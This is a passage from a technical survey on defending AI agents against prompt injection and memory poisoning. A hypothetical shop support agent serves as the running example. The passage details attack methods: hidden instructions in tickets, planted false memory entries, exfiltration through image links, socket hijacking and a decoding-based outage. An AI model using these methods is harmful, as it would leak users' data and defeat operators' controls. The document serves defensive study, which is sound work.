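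On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%. In a test with o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any human decision, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action.

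Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of harmful requests even with the best display, whereas Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch every one. Mistakenly endorsing a text can do more damage than mistakenly approving a request, because the endorsement covers everything the agent later does based on that text. If an employee endorses a ticket without noticing an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, that instruction becomes trusted too. The approval screen should therefore show the text exactly as the model receives it.

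### What a sidecar can add to an existing agent

If all tool calls and results pass through a sidecar, it can keep one trust level per session without changes to the agent. The sidecar lowers the level when an untrusted result arrives, then refuses sensitive calls or sends them to a person. More precise tracking needs more cooperation from the agent.

| Control | What a sidecar can do alone | What requires changes to the agent |
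|---|---|---|
| One trust level per session | All of it | Nothing |
| Limits on who may read data | Search outgoing text for known sensitive values | Follow data that the model has reworded |
| Labels on single values | Compare a call's arguments with values from trusted sources | Carry each label through the agent's own code |
| Planner that does not read untrusted text | Replace text with a variable's name, and put it back in later calls | Teach the planner to use variables and query a quarantined model |
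| Plan fixed before reading | Enforce a list of permitted steps | Replace the agent's loop with a planner and interpreter, as in CaMeL |

Narisetty and colleagues make a similar distinction. They classify CaMeL as a rewrite of the agent and FIDES as a replacement for its planner, while Progent can work as a proxy. But Progent's proxy checks a call's arguments without tracking where they came from.

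AgentArmor, a ByteDance system described in *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tries to work out the missing links while the agent runs. It builds a graph of prompts, tool results and tool calls, infers which earlier text led to each new call, and checks the labels along those links before the tool runs. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success to 3% and lowered task completion by about 1%. It needs hooks that expose the agent's steps, and it can mislabel a call if it infers the wrong link. NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), also looks for copied text and indirect influence, but it can't stop the call because it analyses the record afterwards.

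### Kairos and holding actions until more is known

Kairos, which Hempel and colleagues published in October 2026, runs outside the agent and doesn't require changes to it. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and everything it sends out passes through a proxy on the host. Changes to the user's working files first go to a separate copy. The virtual machine isolates the agent from the proxy more strongly than if the proxy were a sidecar in the agent's pod, because the two don't share a network address or a kernel.

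The operator's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations allowed to receive it. Kairos refuses an action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as an email's recipient, match values from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It holds most others, and the agent continues with a stand-in response as if the action had succeeded. A judge, normally a language model, later decides whether to release the held action. If the agent can't continue without the real response, as when it fetches a web page, the judge has to decide at once.

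Hempel and colleagues show why delaying judgment on a change can help. In their example, a web guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the project. Legitimate guides often include such steps too, so Kairos holds the change in the separate copy. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt gives the judge the evidence to discard the script.

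In the shop, an email to an outside address that appears only in a ticket would fail the match, so Kairos would hold it. The judge would receive the employee's request, the email and the origin of the address. The judge can't overrule the policy's refusals, but its input includes the attacker's text, which could cause it to release the email wrongly.

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, undefended and with Kairos | Tasks completed with no attack, undefended and with Kairos |
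|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn (open-ended tasks), GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo (adaptive attacks), GPT-4o mini | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. The judge raised token use by 17.7% without attacks and 33.6% under attack. A stricter version, which refused everything the policy didn't approve, had about the same attack success on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The policy therefore provided most of the security, and the judge let the agent complete tasks that the stricter version blocked.

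Held actions can still disrupt a task. On AgentDyn, Kairos reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, and the drop was largest for tasks that had to continue past two or more held actions.

These benchmarks simulate their tools, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter and did not test the virtual machine's boundary. The adapter gave Kairos each tool's name and arguments, while a real deployment would give it only files and network requests, which are harder to interpret. The researchers also ran each configuration only once. AutoDojo's attacker rewrote each attack over six rounds, but its only feedback was whether the attack had worked. The attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

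### Fixed policy, approval and taint tracking together

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, compared fixed policies, human approval and taint tracking on one set of 13 tasks. Their November study tested the policies and text filters on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, with 156 attack attempts for each combination of defence and model. The strictest policy allowed only the actions the user's task required and stopped confidential data from leaving.

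| Defence | 1.5B model: attacks that succeeded, tasks completed | 7B model: attacks that succeeded, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 50% | 86%, 99% |
| List of permitted tools | 42%, 78% | 67%, 99% |
| Careful checks on arguments | 9%, 68% | 22%, 95% |
| Policy for each task | 1%, 71% | 8%, 99% |
| Policy for each task and text filters | 0%, 44% | 0%, 100% |

With a policy for each task in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attempts, so the protection came from the policy. The policy also helped the smaller model finish more tasks by blocking that model's own unauthorised calls. But the researchers used the same list of authorised actions to write the policy and to score the attacks, so a low score was partly built into the test. They also didn't adapt the attacks to the defences.

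Aljumaily and colleagues tested approval and taint tracking only in simulation. They made assumptions about how often reviewers miss a harmful call and how quickly they tire, and assumed that the taint mark survives 95% of the time. When the attacker fully controlled the agent, the policy alone let through at least one unauthorised action in 23.1% of runs. Requiring human approval for the most severe actions changed nothing, because the policy already blocked them. Also requiring approval for less severe actions once the agent had read untrusted content reduced the rate to 8.7%. Under this rule, reviewers received 0.57 requests per ordinary task, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 0.8 percentage points.

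Without a fixed policy, the simulated attacker succeeded in every run by asking repeatedly until a reviewer approved a severe action. A limit of one approval request per session reduced its success rate to 17.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about reviewers, but the limit is simple and a sidecar can enforce it. When taint tracking failed completely, the combined system was as safe as the policy alone, which is a good reason not to relax the policy when adding taint tracking.

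### Provenance lost inside the model

A model can reword or combine what it reads, and labels on its input don't carry over to its output. Using one label for the whole context avoids this problem, but it blocks a lot of work because it treats everything as untrusted. Kairos instead compares the values that go into the model with those that come out, on the assumption that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise them.

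A failed match has different consequences for the two kinds of label. If the model rewrites a trusted address and Kairos can't match it, Kairos holds a harmless email. But Kairos may treat the customer list as public data if the agent has encoded it and the match fails. The recipient check would still apply, but it wouldn't stop the list from going to an attacker whose address was already trusted.

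Data can also leak without appearing in any message, which is called an implicit flow. For example, a ticket might lead the agent to reply only if a customer named Smith has an open order. The reply doesn't mention Smith, but its arrival reveals that the order exists. FIDES makes no guarantee against implicit flows, because preventing them would block most useful calls after the agent has read anything confidential. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two similar leaks in its own system, one of which used an error that the attacker could trigger.

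### Wrong labels at the source

Labels are only as reliable as the decision about which sources to trust. Most of these systems trust what the user types, so if an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the email gets the employee's trust level. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES trusts unlabelled data, so a forgotten label gives an attacker's text full authority. A sidecar should treat unlabelled data as untrusted.

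A single database record can mix trusted and untrusted data. The shop sets the price of order 7731, but the customer typed the delivery instructions. The hostile text in ForcedLeak also came from the company's own database. The shop therefore has to label each field by who could have written it, not by which system returned it. Values the agent writes to memory need labels too, or claims from the ticket will look like the shop's own notes in a later session.

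Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a database agent and a coordinating agent that both receive an attacker's text as tool output, so CaMeL marks it as untrusted for both. If the database agent instead put the text into a request to another agent, that agent might treat it as an instruction from its user unless the label was sent with the message.

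### Leaks through allowed destinations

Default-deny egress limits which hosts an agent can reach, but an attacker may be able to use an allowed host. In the GitHub case, private data could leave through GitHub, which a coding agent has to reach. A label that lists permitted readers can catch this if the policy distinguishes between destinations on the same host. Private code has only a few permitted readers, but a policy that approves all of github.com would let the agent post it in a public project's pull request, which anyone can read.

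The leak may start from the employee's browser rather than the agent's pod. Willison points out that an agent can put stolen data in a link or the address of an image. If the employee's chat window loads the image automatically, the browser sends the data to the attacker, and the pod's egress rules never apply. The shop can stop the chat window from loading outside images, and the sidecar can remove links that the agent constructed. Meta similarly suggests limiting an AI travel agent's web requests to addresses that came from trusted sources.

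Reader labels also depend on an up-to-date list of destinations, so somebody has to keep checking who controls each one, as ForcedLeak's expired domain shows.

Some harmful actions violate no label-based rule. The attacks that got past Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest policy all involved one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker made it write a false pressure reading. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that similar attacks got past four independently built systems, including one involving a payment that the user had asked the agent to make according to a document. The agent was supposed to follow the document, so labelling the document untrusted could not show whether the amount was correct.

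## Protecting stored memory

Labels that last for one session can't protect what the agent saves for later ones, such as the false finance contact from ticket 4012.

### Kinds of memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements, such as a customer's preferred delivery day. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up, so a false entry there directly controls what the agent does.

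The simplest store is a text file of notes. A vector store converts each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts each new request in the same way and returns the entries with the closest numbers. A request about "the monthly figures" can bring back a note about the finance team, even if the two share no words. Many agents also use context compaction. When a conversation nears the model's context limit, a model summarises the earlier turns and the agent continues from the summary.

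An agent may save something because a text it reads contains an instruction to save it, because its standing instructions are to keep useful information, or because the software is summarising a long conversation. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. A filter has an obvious phrase to look for only when the text contains an explicit order to remember.

### How the false contact comes back

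On Monday the agent reads ticket 4012 and writes a note in its own words that lists the outside address as the verified contact for finance. Two weeks later, a different employee asks it to send the monthly figures to finance. The vector store returns the note, and the agent puts the outside address on the email.

Nothing in the second session looks hostile. The context holds an employee's request, the shop's figures and a short note that resembles any other contact entry. If the sidecar starts each session at the trusted level and treats the agent's notes as the shop's own data, the session stays trusted. The rule that replies may go only to the customer on the ticket doesn't apply, because this task has no ticket. The shop needs another rule for internal reports, and if that rule allows any finance contact in the notes, the sidecar will approve the attacker's address.

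### Checks on writing

The sidecar has its best chance to record where a note came from when the agent writes it, since the ticket is still in the context. An entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "key": "finance_contact",
  "value": "Verified finance contact: reports@outside.example",
  "origin": "customer text, ticket 4012",
  "written_for": "employee@shop.example",
  "written": "2026-11-30",
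  "expires": "2026-12-30"
}
```

The sidecar has to fill in each note's origin itself. A hijacked agent could falsely write "staff directory", and even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may be unable to identify which part of its context a fact came from. If the sidecar can't trace the fact, it can give the note the lowest trust level of anything the agent has read in that session. Most notes about tickets will then count as untrusted. This matters little for a note about a delivery day, because the agent needs no special authority to use it.

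A content check that looks for hostile text would miss the finance note, which contains none. A stricter rule limits the kinds of information the agent may save, for example by refusing email addresses, account numbers and statements about who may approve what. Dash and colleagues recommend such narrow rules as the simplest first defence, because agents often have only a vague instruction to save anything relevant or important.

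The sidecar can also control who may write to each key. Finance staff could maintain "finance_contact" through the shop's own administration page, while the agent could read it but not change it. ACF-SDK has a list of permitted memory keys, but the list doesn't distinguish between writers. If the shop adds "finance_contact" so that the agent can read it, the agent can also overwrite it.

### Checks on reading

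Someone may have altered the memory store since the agent wrote a note, and the facts behind the note may have changed. The sidecar should check the note's signature, age, origin and current authority before the agent uses it.

The sidecar can sign an entry's key, value, origin, user and dates with HMAC, as the hook library does with its messages. In an example from the documentation for *acrf-memory-guard*, a small Python package, an attacker edits a stored record to change John from a junior developer to a system administrator. The altered record no longer matches its signature, so it won't load.

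ACF-SDK's developers also plan to sign entries, but the current version doesn't yet fully apply the integrity and provenance checks in their design. Even then, a signature will prove only that an entry passed through the sidecar and hasn't changed since. The false finance contact passed through the sidecar on Monday, so it has a valid signature. The agent also must not have access to the signing key. The package above reads its secret from an environment variable, and an agent that shares that environment could sign any entry.

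A signature on a memory entry also doesn't show what the model received, because the memory system may select only some entries and shorten them. *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) proposes a second signed record that identifies the source entries and the exact text delivered to the model. This record would help an investigator establish which entry misled the agent, but it wouldn't show whether an entry is true.

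| Check on the finance note two weeks later | Result |
|---|---|
| Has anyone altered it since the sidecar signed it? | No, so it passes |
| Has it expired? | No, so it passes |
| Who supplied the information? | A customer, so it can't authorise an email of company data |
| Does the shop's staff directory list this address for finance today? | No, so the sidecar refuses the email |

The directory lookup also catches notes that are out of date. Suppose a manager asked the agent in September to copy a contractor into the monthly report email, and the contractor left in November. The agent's note of this request still has a trustworthy origin and a valid signature, but the email is no longer authorised. A note can remind the agent of an arrangement, but the sidecar should check the current permission each time.

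### What the attack studies found

In an early study, *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker had some access to the memory store. They added a few false examples to the memories of three agents: one that planned a car's movements, one that answered general questions and one that handled health records. They also searched for a short trigger phrase that made the retrieval system return those examples whenever a request contained it. The agents handled requests without the phrase almost normally.

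The attack added 20 false examples to the driving agent's memory of about 23,000 entries, 4 to the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and 2 to the health agent's memory of about 700 entries. In 82% of tests with the trigger, every example the agent retrieved was false, and in 63% the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision. The success rate of more than 80% in the paper's abstract matches the retrieval figure, not the final one. The attack also needs the trigger in the user's request, which an outsider can't easily arrange. The models tested were GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3, which are weak by current standards.

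*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker has direct access to the memory store or the agent. Dash and colleagues instead tested an attacker who knew neither the model nor the memory's contents and could only put text in something the agent would read, such as a web page, file or email. They built 3,240 test cases and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. After the agent had read the hostile text, a judge model checked the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction. If the instruction was there, they asked the agent a related question in a new session, and the judge model checked whether the instruction influenced the response.

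In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of attempts that stored the instruction in memory, and the second is the share of those stored instructions that influenced the later session.

| Method of attack | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Order the agent to remember something | 18.3%, 44.2% | 42.7%, 86.3% |
| Make the order depend on a common reply from the user | 67.9%, 13.8% | 76.0%, 92.8% |
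| Repeat a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.1%, 11.3% | 85.2%, 69.9% |
| State a false fact that looks worth saving | 8.3%, 5.9% | 64.5%, 42.1% |
| Invent a record of a past success | 31.7%, 11.7% | 73.3%, 35.5% |
| Add a harmful step to a task that becomes a procedure | Not applicable | 58.3%, 61.7% |

Multiplying each pair and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from their design. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent calls a search tool, whereas HERMES saves information more readily and loads its stored memory into every new session. Both features help HERMES learn from past work, but they also make it easier to poison.

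Dash and colleagues also tried four text filters made to detect prompt injection. The best one detected 84% of the attacks that contained orders or other obvious signals, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Retraining two of the filters on memory attacks and adapting the best one made little overall difference. The study was limited to one model, and for email, Slack and web pages, the researchers supplied the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of having the agent fetch it.

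The November study *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) put one hostile passage in a tool result, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, on each of five memory systems. In the main test, with GPT-5.6-Luna, the attack succeeded in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When another model tailored the passage to the memory system, the range rose to between 30% and 71%.

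The memory systems differed mostly in what they returned. Four of the five stored the untuned passage in at least 97% of runs, while Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, stored it in only 61%. Graphiti almost always stored the passage but returned it in only a third of later sessions, because it searches relationships between facts rather than the original text. These differences offer some accidental protection, but an attacker who knows the system can write a passage that it will store and return.

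### Authority that never exceeds its source

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three kinds of "laundering", in which an untrusted claim comes to look trustworthy. The agent can rewrite the claim as its own note, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several copies that seem to confirm each other. Checking the note's wording doesn't help, and a record of how the note was derived may break when the agent paraphrases.

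Louck's system therefore fixes the authority of each entry when the entry is stored in memory, based on the channel it came through. Text from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can inform one, and outside text has no authority to cause one. An entry that draws on several sources gets the lowest authority among them, as under Biba's rule, but its authority label stays with it in later sessions.

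The finance note draws on a customer's ticket, so it has no authority, no matter how the agent words it. When the agent tries to email the monthly figures, the system traces the recipient to that note. It allows the email only if two independent trusted sources confirm the address or the employee approves this exact email. The approval works only once, and changing the recipient cancels it.

Louck used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement for two independent confirmations. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry caused a consequential action without those confirmations or fresh approval. The checker also verified that every step from a safe state led to another safe state, even from states the model would never reach. Louck extends this result to any number of entries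 and sessions with a handwritten argument that no program has checked.

The guarantee holds only if the origin labels are correct. If the shop marks the whole ticket system as a trusted tool, ticket 4012 becomes a trusted source and the proof offers no protection. The guarantee also covers only consequential actions, so a false note can still lead the agent to give a customer a wrong answer.

In tests on eight models, laundered claims led the model to take the action the attacker wanted 68% of the time with no defence and 47% with a defence that traced how notes were derived. With Louck's system, all 192 attempts at each type of laundering failed. On Mem0, attacks succeeded in half of 96 runs without the system and in none with it, even though Mem0 rewrites what it stores. The zero success rates follow mostly from the system's rule, and Louck also built the defences used for comparison.

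A harder problem in practice is working out which memory an action depends on. Louck did this in some tests by matching text, but admits that an attacker could disguise a value to avoid the match. The rule also creates extra work. If an untrusted note contains the correct finance address, one trusted directory isn't enough to confirm it, so the employee has to approve the email. An attacker could plant correct addresses to cause more of these approval requests.

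### Summaries that change permissions

Compaction can disguise the source of a claim within a single session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) reports on 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the software inserted the model's summary into the conversation as a message from the user. Systems such as Progent write an agent's permissions from the user's request, so after compaction they may mistake the summary for that request.

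The researchers tested this with a version of Progent that wrote a new policy for each request. In one test, the user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, written by the attacker, gave a different account number as plain data. After compaction, the user asked to pay the rent. GPT-4o's policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases when it was based on the summary, but never when it was based on the user's own words. In a further test, an agent using a newer model made the payment in 33 of 80 runs.

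The summarising models did recognise injected orders. They marked the attacker's details as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. But they rarely marked an account number that looked like any other record. Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the chance that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the chance that it accepts one from the attacker's record. Then

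*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If the attacker copies the format of real notices perfectly, the distance is 0, and the system must accept both kinds equally often. A better summarising prompt can't change that.

A summary can also lose a restriction. In 78 of 410 banking cases where the summary left out the attacker's account, the new policy still allowed a payment to that account, because a policy that names no recipient permits any. Permissions can also change without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user. In the shop, an employee might tell the agent at 9:00 not to issue kettle refunds that day, and a summary at 11:00 might omit this. The sidecar's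 fixed limits on refunds would still apply, but the employee's instruction would be lost.

The proposed solution lets the agent read the summary but gives the permission system only the user's original messages, which the software signs and numbers as they arrive. A gate checks that every message is present, unaltered and in order. If anything is missing, it blocks all tool calls until the next valid request. In 40 test tasks under attack, seven attacks succeeded without the gate. None succeeded when the gate was in place and the agent read the summary. The check took less than half a millisecond, but the tests used replayed sessions, and the gate is not yet part of a working product.

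The numbering matters when the agent can edit its own session or memory files, because hostile code could copy an old, correctly signed user message to a later point in the conversation. A simpler filter that used labels to exclude summaries accepted such copies in all 76 transcripts tested, while the numbered gate rejected them. The gate can't protect the user when they delegate the choice, for example by asking the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives. It would then need proof of who wrote the notice.

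### Expiry, rollback and separate users

An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm. In Yang and colleagues' longest runs, the attack's influence faded in four of the five memory systems. In Letta, which keeps a core set of memories in every context, it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, so the shop can't rely on the influence fading without an expiry date. A customer's delivery preference might last a year, but an address that receives company data should expire when its approval does.

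When an agent rewrites its notes, each new note needs the earliest expiry date among its sources. Otherwise every rewrite gives a false contact a later expiry date, and the entry never expires.

Deleting the original note may not be enough either. With the tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved hostile material retrieved at least one entry that the memory system had created or changed after the first attack. Yang and colleagues did not copy retrieved memories directly into new ones, so the material spread through what the agent said and did under its influence. A search for the attacker's address could miss a later note such as "finance confirmed receipt of the November figures".

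To find such notes, the sidecar has to record which entries the agent had read when it wrote each new one. The shop can then quarantine every entry derived from ticket 4012 and let an employee restore the harmless ones. Procedures are harder to repair because HERMES revises them after use and treats steps that ran without error as confirmed, so later steps can come to depend on a harmful step.

Restoring last week's backup is quicker, but it loses a week of good notes and may bring back permissions withdrawn since then. If the backup also resets the counters that detect repeated messages, old signed messages become acceptable again, as Fei and colleagues note. The shop should keep those counters and the list of withdrawn permissions outside the backup. A rollback cannot recover figures the agent has already emailed.

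The store also has to keep each user's data separate. If all the shop's employees share one set of notes, a single poisoned session affects everyone, and private details from one customer's ticket may appear in a reply to another customer. The sidecar should use the authenticated user and the assigned ticket to choose which part of the store to open, because a hijacked agent could ask for another user's part. ACF-SDK doesn't replace this separation, according to its developers. There is also less evidence here, since the studies by Louck and by Dash and colleagues both exclude attacks through shared memory.

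### Memory operations that bypass the network

A network proxy can't enforce most of these checks, because much of an agent's memory never crosses the network.

| Memory operation | What a network proxy can inspect |
|---|---|
| The agent edits a note on its own disk | Nothing |
| The agent searches a vector store inside its own process | Nothing, unless it uses an outside service to compute the embeddings |
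| The agent saves an entry to a memory service on another machine | The request, if the proxy understands the protocol |
| That service merges or rewrites its entries | Nothing that happens inside the service |
| A model summarises a long conversation | The text sent to the provider and the summary that comes back |
| An operator restores a local file from a backup | Nothing |

The proxy can find the false contact when the agent next sends its context to the model provider. By then the contact is only a line in the agent's notes, and nothing in the request connects it to ticket 4012.

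A hook can check local reads and writes while their origin is still known, but only if the agent's code calls it every time. The operator can make the check harder to avoid by keeping the memory store in a volume that only the sidecar's container can open, so that the agent has to go through the sidecar to reach any stored memory. The agent will still need some disk space for temporary files, which it can use as an unchecked second memory unless the operator erases that space after each session.

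## Attacks on the sidecar and the cost of running it

Most of these controls protect the shop by moving keys or decisions from the agent to the sidecar. The sidecar now holds the payment key and the key that signs stored notes, reads every ticket in plain text and decides which refunds go through. An attacker who takes over the agent still has to get past the sidecar, but one who takes over the sidecar can approve any request, and those approvals will look ordinary in the log.

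In Sharif's draft, the sidecar fetches each credential from a secret manager, uses it for one operation and then discards it. An attacker who copies the sidecar's memory therefore gets very little, but one who controls the running sidecar can fetch more credentials, because the secret manager is set up to grant the sidecar's requests.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source proxy that gives programs one interface to many model providers, so it often holds the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install packages from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that doesn't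 belong to the project.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known flaws. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three mistakes that made this possible. Their build system did not pin Trivy to a specific version, ran the scan in the same environment as the release steps, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there as environment variables. The attackers used the credentials to upload packages directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub was unaffected, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

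Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital (2026) puts the upload and the quarantine almost three hours apart. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* reports 3.4 million downloads of the package in a single day. It also reports that people noticed the malware only because a bug made it start processes endlessly and crash a machine.

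Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected by the March attack because the image specifies the exact version of every package it needs. The shop can fix the package versions in its sidecar too, and can identify the image by its hash, since a publisher can move a version label to a different image. Fixed versions delay security updates, so somebody has to review and install them. LiteLLM now also signs its images, but a signature would not have helped in March if the signing key had been in the same environment as the stolen credentials.

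A strict egress policy on the sidecar would have blocked the upload to the false domain. Without one, removing the package isn't enough. Datadog Security Labs advises treating all credentials on any machine that installed either version as exposed, which for the shop would mean replacing every key the sidecar could reach.

### Policy files, the socket and the shared key

ACF-SDK watches its policy files and loads any change without a restart. This is useful in an emergency, but anyone who can write to those files can change what the sidecar allows. Sharif's sidecar also reloads its policy from a ConfigMap, a Kubernetes object that stores settings. Even if the file is read-only inside the agent's container, the agent can still change the policy if its service account can edit the ConfigMap through the Kubernetes API.

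ACF-SDK's planned telemetry includes a hash of the policy file with each decision. The shop could raise an alarm when the hash doesn't match any approved version. This would catch a changed file, though a compromised sidecar could report a false hash.

The local socket is another weak point. ACF-SDK's sidecar listens at /tmp/acf.sock, and on most Linux systems any program can create files in /tmp. If a hostile program creates a socket with that name before the sidecar starts, the agent's library will connect to it. Replies are unsigned, so that program can approve any request by returning the byte for ALLOW. Placing the socket in a directory where only the sidecar can create files prevents this.

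A socket's file permissions determine who can connect to it. Datadog's *The Docker socket file should have permissions of 660 or stricter* recommends limiting Docker's socket to its owner and group, because anyone who can use it controls the whole machine. Operators often have the opposite problem: their own application can't open the socket. Vish, a user of the policy engine Cerbos, reported this on its forum, and the reply suggested a setting whose example value, 766, lets every user connect. In a pod, only containers that share the socket's volume could exploit that, but it's still safer to put the agent and sidecar in a common group and deny access to everyone else.

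In ACF-SDK's setup instructions, the operator puts the same signing key in the environment of both the sidecar and the agent. A program started by the agent will normally inherit that environment, so a script the agent writes and runs could read the key. Hostile code with the key can send the sidecar repeated test messages, rewording an attack until the sidecar returns ALLOW.

The sidecar therefore needs a different key for signing stored notes. It can identify callers without a shared secret by using Linux to look up the user and process that opened the connection. However, hostile code inside the agent's process would still pass as the agent.

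### Sealing a proxy in attested hardware

Many agents reach their models through a router, a gateway that forwards requests to several providers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, consider what happens if the router's operator is the attacker. The router decrypts each request and reply, so the operator can copy secrets from them. The operator can also rewrite a tool call, or replace a package name in an install command with a similar name that leads to malware. If the router does this only when a certain keyword appears, routine tests will probably miss it.

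Their solution, AEGIS, is unrelated to the cluster monitor of the same name. It puts the code that handles plain text in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't read. A session works as follows:

1. In advance, the client reviews the published source code, builds it and records the hash of the result, called the measurement.
2. A small program beside the agent sends the enclave a fresh random number.
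3. The hardware returns a signed statement containing the measurement of the running code, the random number and a hash of the enclave's certificate.
4. The program checks all three, and sends the agent's request only if they match.
5. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to a provider address built into its code.

All four kinds of attack succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The relay accounted for 3.7 of those milliseconds, which it would add even without an enclave. A four-megabyte request took 183 milliseconds longer. The code that handles the plain text is 851 lines long, much closer to meeting Anderson's requirement of a mechanism small enough to analyse. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, the coding agent Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.

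Attestation proves which code is running, but the review in the first step has to establish that the code is safe. Xie and colleagues also assume an honest model provider and exclude attacks that physically target the hardware or infer secrets from its behaviour. The operator can still measure the size and timing of encrypted messages, which can be enough to reconstruct some of the text in a streamed reply.

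The design would do little to solve the shop's main problem, because it would deliver ticket 4012 to the model with the hostile text intact. AEGIS also stores the provider keys on the ordinary host, where malware like LiteLLM's could find them. The shop could put its policy engine inside an enclave too, but then reviewers would have far more code to check. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines to check, while the nearest comparable gateway has 10,434 because it does more work inside its enclave.

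### When the sidecar stops

When the sidecar fails, the agent either stops working (failing closed) or continues without protection (failing open). The sidecar's placement sometimes determines which happens. For example, if only the sidecar holds the payment key, the agent can't issue refunds during an outage. With a hook, the outcome depends on the agent's code. An error handler that logs a failed check and continues makes the hook fail open, perhaps unintentionally. A sidecar that hangs may also leave the agent waiting indefinitely, so the hook needs a time limit, after which it treats the missing verdict as a refusal.

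An attacker can try to cause the outage, for example by exploiting ACF-SDK's repeated decoding of URL codes. The code for a percent sign is "%25", so if a ticket contains a percent sign followed by 50,000 copies of "25", each pass removes only one copy. Unless ACF-SDK limits the number of passes, the sidecar has to process about 2.5 billion characters for this 100-kilobyte ticket. The sidecar needs limits on ticket size and decoding passes. The shop should also send any ticket that fails twice to an employee so that it doesn't hold up the rest.

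The right response depends on whether somebody can undo the action later.

| Step | While the sidecar is unavailable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's returns policy | Continue with an approved copy | The shop wrote the text |
| Read a new ticket | Wait | Hostile text would stay in the context after the sidecar returned |
| Draft a reply | Save the draft for a later check | Nothing has left the shop |
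| Save a note | Hold it outside the memory store | A false note could outlast the outage |
| Issue a refund, send an email or delete a record | Refuse, or pass to an employee | Nobody can reliably undo it |

A hijacked agent could ignore these rules, so the payment service should accept refund requests only from the sidecar, identified by its certificate, or from a logged-in employee. If the shop lets the agent read tickets while the sidecar is down, the sidecar should treat that session as untrusted once it is running again, because it has no record of what the agent read.

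A backup check can avoid the choice between stopping and running unprotected. *Meshlib* (Mostafaei and Van Liempd, 2026) moves policy checks from a proxy into the service that receives each request. The proxy continues to check traffic unless the new check has confirmed that it has the current policy. The shop could similarly use its gateway as a backup, with a shorter list of permitted actions. A second copy of the sidecar would be a weaker backup, because a ticket that crashes one would probably crash both.

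### Delay over a whole task

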